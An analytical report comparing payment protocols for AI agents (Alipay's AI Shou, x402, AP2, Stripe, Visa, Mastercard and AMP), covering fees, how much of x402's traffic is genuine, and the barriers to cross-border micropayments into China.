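*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that earlier attempts at tiny online payments failed because of this human step. Cryptocurrencies made transfers cheaper, but people still didn't want to decide whether each web page was worth a cent. If that is right, the spending allowances and metered charging that Alipay added after April matter more than a low fee. The argument is persuasive for searches, but it doesn't show that people want agents to buy them.

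Signatures protect different parties in A2M and x402. In A2M, the seller signs the bill so that the buyer's agent can't lower the price. In x402, the buyer signs the amount and the recipient, so the seller and the facilitator can't raise the price or redirect the money. The x402 seller doesn't normally sign its bill, though an optional extension allows it. An x402 buyer's software reads the terms before signing, whereas an Alipay agent passes on the bill without needing to decode it.

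An x402 buyer may know less about the seller than an Alipay buyer does. Alipay displays the name of a merchant that has signed up with it. An x402 bill gives a wallet address, a string of characters that doesn't show who owns the wallet.

Alipay also takes payment earlier than Coinbase's version of x402 does. Alipay takes the 0.02 yuan before the agent makes its second request. In Coinbase's version, the server prepares the report before charging for it. If the server crashes while preparing the report, the buyer loses nothing and the authorisation expires. The authorisation in the specification's example is valid for 65 seconds.

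A seller may go unpaid if its server delivers the report right after checking the payment, to save a second, because the transfer can still fail. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* traces several classes of security bug to this gap between checking a payment and collecting it. Coinbase warns that a buyer may also pay twice if the blockchain is slow to confirm and the agent signs a new payment while the first is pending.

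Once an ordinary x402 payment has settled, the buyer can't reverse it, so any refund depends on the seller's goodwill.

### What an x402 seller needs

A seller can add x402 to an existing server by installing a software package and setting a wallet address and a price. Base publishes an example that takes about 20 lines of code. It also offers OpenClaw users a skill that sets up a paid service from one sentence, such as a request to charge $0.01 for market data. Sellers don't need to sign an acquiring contract first, but they need an access key from Coinbase to use its facilitator. The facilitator checks both parties to each payment against US sanctions lists.

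Businesses that already use Coinbase's checkout can take x402 payments through it, according to *Coinbase adds AI agent & USDT payments for merchants* (Bacudo, 2026), so they don't have to run a payment server. More than 5,000 companies used Coinbase Business in August, but that figure covers all its customers, not just those selling to agents.

Base says there is no minimum payment, but the facilitator's fee sets one in practice. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* lists the first 1,000 blockchain transactions each month as free and charges $0.001 for each one after. That fee is about a third of the price of the 0.02 yuan report. A seller of 10,000 such reports in a month would pay $9, or about 61 yuan, out of revenue of 200 yuan. Alipay's fee would be 1.20 yuan at the 0.6% rate assumed earlier, unless Alipay rounds up the fee on each sale.

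The seller could avoid most of the x402 fee by combining payments. Coinbase's facilitator can settle thousands of payments in one blockchain transaction, and Circle, which issues USDC, has a similar service. But Coinbase has withdrawn this option from its main software kit for sellers because a fault could let a server accept a payment that the seller never received.

Cards are much worse for sales this small because of their fixed fees. According to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), the payment company Stripe charges a standard US online rate of 2.9% plus $0.30. The $0.30 alone is about 100 times the price of the report.

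### How much of x402's traffic is real?

Because x402 payments are on public ledgers, outsiders can study them in a way they can't study Alipay's. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 136.7 million payments on Base in the 280 days up to 23 June 2026. They were worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each.

The researchers traced which wallets had funded which others, then grouped the connected ones into clusters. They sorted the payments by whether the money left its cluster:

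| Type of payment | Share of payments | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: between wallets in a linked group | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| To someone outside any linked group | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

In November 2025, three wallets sent about 27 million payments to themselves, then all stopped within two seconds. Such payments cost the wallet's owner almost nothing because the facilitator pays the gas fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that gas fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $356,000.

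Some internal payments may reflect real business, since a company that runs wallets for many customers would also fund them from one place. The paper therefore gives a range for genuine payments, from the $187,861 that demonstrably went from unlinked buyers to services in Coinbase's public catalogue to the $20.3 million that wasn't provably fictitious. The lower figure is about $670 a day for all those sellers together.

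Few sellers in the catalogue have earned much, which is discouraging for a one-person company. Its 25,163 listings on Base shared just 811 recipients. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, with median lifetime revenue of $3.96, and 249 had earned at least $10. Some successful sellers may be missing because they don't advertise there.

Neither system's payment total is a good measure of demand from agents. Milk tea coupons increased Alipay's total, though real people did order the drinks. Much of the x402 total involved no outside customer, but it does show that x402 can carry a very large number of small payments.

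### Google, OpenAI and Stripe

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2 records what a user has authorised and leaves the payment itself to a card, bank transfer or stablecoin. The user can sign either a particular shopping cart or an advance instruction, such as a maximum price for a pair of shoes. The signed record could help settle disputes over whether an agent exceeded its authority.

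AP2 can work with x402, and Google is a member of the x402 Foundation. Ant International and UnionPay International were among AP2's launch partners, so it has some support from companies connected to China's payment networks.

OpenAI and Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. It lets a person buy from a shop inside a chatbot, while the shop remains the seller. The buyer confirms the order, and the shop receives a payment token that works only for that purchase. This is more like ordering coffee through Qwen than buying a search through AI Shou. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled back its own checkout in ChatGPT and let merchants use their own checkouts, which is consistent with Walmart's disappointing conversion rates in ChatGPT.

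Stripe's machine payments are closer to Alipay's product. In March 2026 Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo released the Machine Payments Protocol, which also starts with a 402 code and can use stablecoins or cards. Its bill follows the format in the draft on the internet standards body's site, so an agent needs different software from what it uses for A2M or x402.

Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (April 2026) described x402 as one of at least two competing standards for payments between machines. Stripe backs both its own protocol and the x402 Foundation, so a seller who uses Stripe may not have to choose.

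### Visa and Mastercard

The card networks want agents to use the cards people already have. In a test that Visa (2026) announced in May, an agent started a card payment with the cardholder's consent, and the card's issuer, Bank of China (Hong Kong), approved it. In August Visa announced another trial with the bank, which is to connect its agent to China Mobile Hong Kong and the restaurant guide OpenRice.

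Britain was at a similar stage in July. HSBC UK (2026) reported that an AI agent had completed a purchase on a real shop's website and said that customers would "soon" be able to buy this way. These tests are useful but don't show widespread use.

Cards suit a hotel booking much better than a search costing 0.02 yuan. Visa and the data company Artemis acknowledged this problem in a July report, according to Zhitongcaijing's investor news item *AI smart payments blocked* (2026). Mastercard has a separate programme, Agent Pay for Machines, which it describes in the Linux Foundation's announcement as a way to bring payments between machines to businesses. Visa and Mastercard have both joined the x402 Foundation, perhaps because card payments with a fixed fee can't compete for sales worth less than a cent.

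### Ant International's protocol

Ant International, the Singapore-based company that runs Alipay+, launched the Agentic Mobile Protocol (AMP) on 28 April, the same day as AI Shou. Alipay's newsroom page describes AMP as an open-source way to connect agents' payments to mobile services. AI Shou helps sellers in mainland China collect money, while AMP is for Ant International's network of wallets and merchants in many countries. Alipay+ says the network reaches more than 2 billion consumers and 150 million merchants, but those figures cover all its business, not just AMP.

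AMP would let different agents and wallets use the same messages, so a wallet company that adopts Alipay+'s preset spending limits wouldn't need a separate connection to every agent.

A wallet also has to identify the agent it is dealing with. In September, 李 reported that Visa, Mastercard and Alipay+ were exploring how to connect their Know Your Agent systems, but didn't mention a launch date. If they succeed, a bank abroad could check an agent once and Alipay could rely on that check, much as a shop relies on a foreign bank to approve a card. They would still have to agree on what a check covers and who pays if it is wrong.

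The main systems compare as follows:

| System | What moves the money | Who authorises each payment | How small a payment can be | What the seller adds | Where it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Shou, April version | Alipay | The user, in the app | Probably 0.01 yuan | Alipay's development kit | Sellers in mainland China |
| WeChat Pay skills | WeChat Pay | The user, in WeChat | Probably 0.01 yuan | An ordinary WeChat Pay checkout, built with AI help | WeChat Pay merchants |
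| UnionPay agent cards | Bank cards | The agent for small sums, the user for large ones | No published minimum | A connection to UnionPay's service | Participating apps in China |
| x402 | Mostly USDC | The agent's wallet software | Less than a cent, but fees matter | A software package and a wallet address | Wherever both sides can legally use the token |
| AP2 | Cards, bank transfers or stablecoins | The user, for one cart or in advance | Depends on the payment method | Support for signed orders | Participating agents and shops |
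| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Mostly cards | The user, in the chat | Fixed card fees rule out tiny sales | A connection to the shop's checkout | Participating chatbots and shops |
| Stripe's machine payments | Stablecoins or cards | The agent, with permission from its user | Less than a cent with stablecoins | Stripe's payment software | Sellers that Stripe supports |
| Visa's agent programme | Cards | The cardholder consents and the bank approves | Fixed card fees rule out tiny sales | A connection for agent orders | Trials in places such as Hong Kong and the UK |
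| AMP | Mobile wallets | Probably the agent, within the user's limits | No published minimum | Probably a connection to Ant International | Ant International's network |

### What would let a foreign agent pay a Chinese seller?

Suppose an agent in California tries to buy the 0.02 yuan report from a one-person company in Chengdu. It can reach the seller's server and receive a 402 code. But if it has only x402 software, it will look for a PAYMENT-REQUIRED header and find Alipay's Payment-Needed header instead.

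This is probably the easiest problem to fix. The user could install Alipay's skill, or the seller could send two bills in the same response. x402 also has room for ordinary money, because its specification accepts currency codes and payment networks other than blockchains. Somebody would have to write the Alipay version, though. *APEX* (2026) notes that most HTTP 402 software still relies on cryptocurrency. (It also mentions an x402 extension called A402, which seems to share only a name with Alipay's protocol.)

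The seller can't take USDC directly. Chinese authorities declared business in virtual currencies illegal in 2021, and in November 2025 the central bank said stablecoins are a form of virtual currency. A licensed company therefore has to turn the buyer's dollars into yuan before paying the seller.

Tourists can already use some foreign wallets in Chinese shops through Alipay+. American PayPal users can pay through Tencent's network by scanning a QR code, according to Xinhua's *Tencent's Weixin Pay enables U.S. PayPal users to pay like locals* (2026). In both cases a person approves the payment on a phone. For an agent to pay this way, the foreign wallet would have to accept Alipay's order, check it against the user's limits and send back a confirmation that Alipay could turn into a payment proof.

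The two sides also need to recognise the same user and agent. Alipay's *Exploration and Practice of Agent Interconnection* (2026), a set of slides for a web standards meeting in April, lists separate account systems as an obstacle even between Alipay and a phone or car assistant. In a cross-border payment, the agent's maker, the wallet and Alipay would probably each hold a different account for the same person. The shared identity work with Visa and Mastercard could connect these accounts, but the wallet would also have to send Alipay details of what the user had allowed the agent to buy.

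The price, a third of a cent, is also too small for a foreign wallet to sensibly charge to a card, so the buyer would need a prepaid balance or a running total. A $5 top-up would cover about 1,700 reports before fees. Someone would also have to choose an exchange rate, round the amounts and refund the buyer if the report never arrived.

Alipay's launch announcement doesn't mention foreign buyers. 李 reports that by September, Alipay and Ant International were offering AI businesses one connection for payments from more than 200 countries and regions. This may already help a Chinese developer sell subscriptions to people abroad. 李 doesn't say whether a one-person company can join, or whether a foreign agent can use the connection to buy a single result.

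Agents will probably make large cross-border purchases before small ones, because a business buying several thousand yuan of stock can afford a card fee and a currency conversion, while a person buying one 0.02 yuan report can't. In July Visa and Lianlian (2026) announced what they called the first live purchase by an agent for a business in Greater China. Lianlian, a Chinese payment company, supplied the agent. Caixin's *Visa, LianLian Automate Cross-Border B2B Payment With AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent compared suppliers, placed an order and paid within preset limits as part of a cross-border purchase. Six days before the announcement, Lianlian had signed an agreement with UnionPay International to develop similar payments, according to Lianlian DigiTech (2026).
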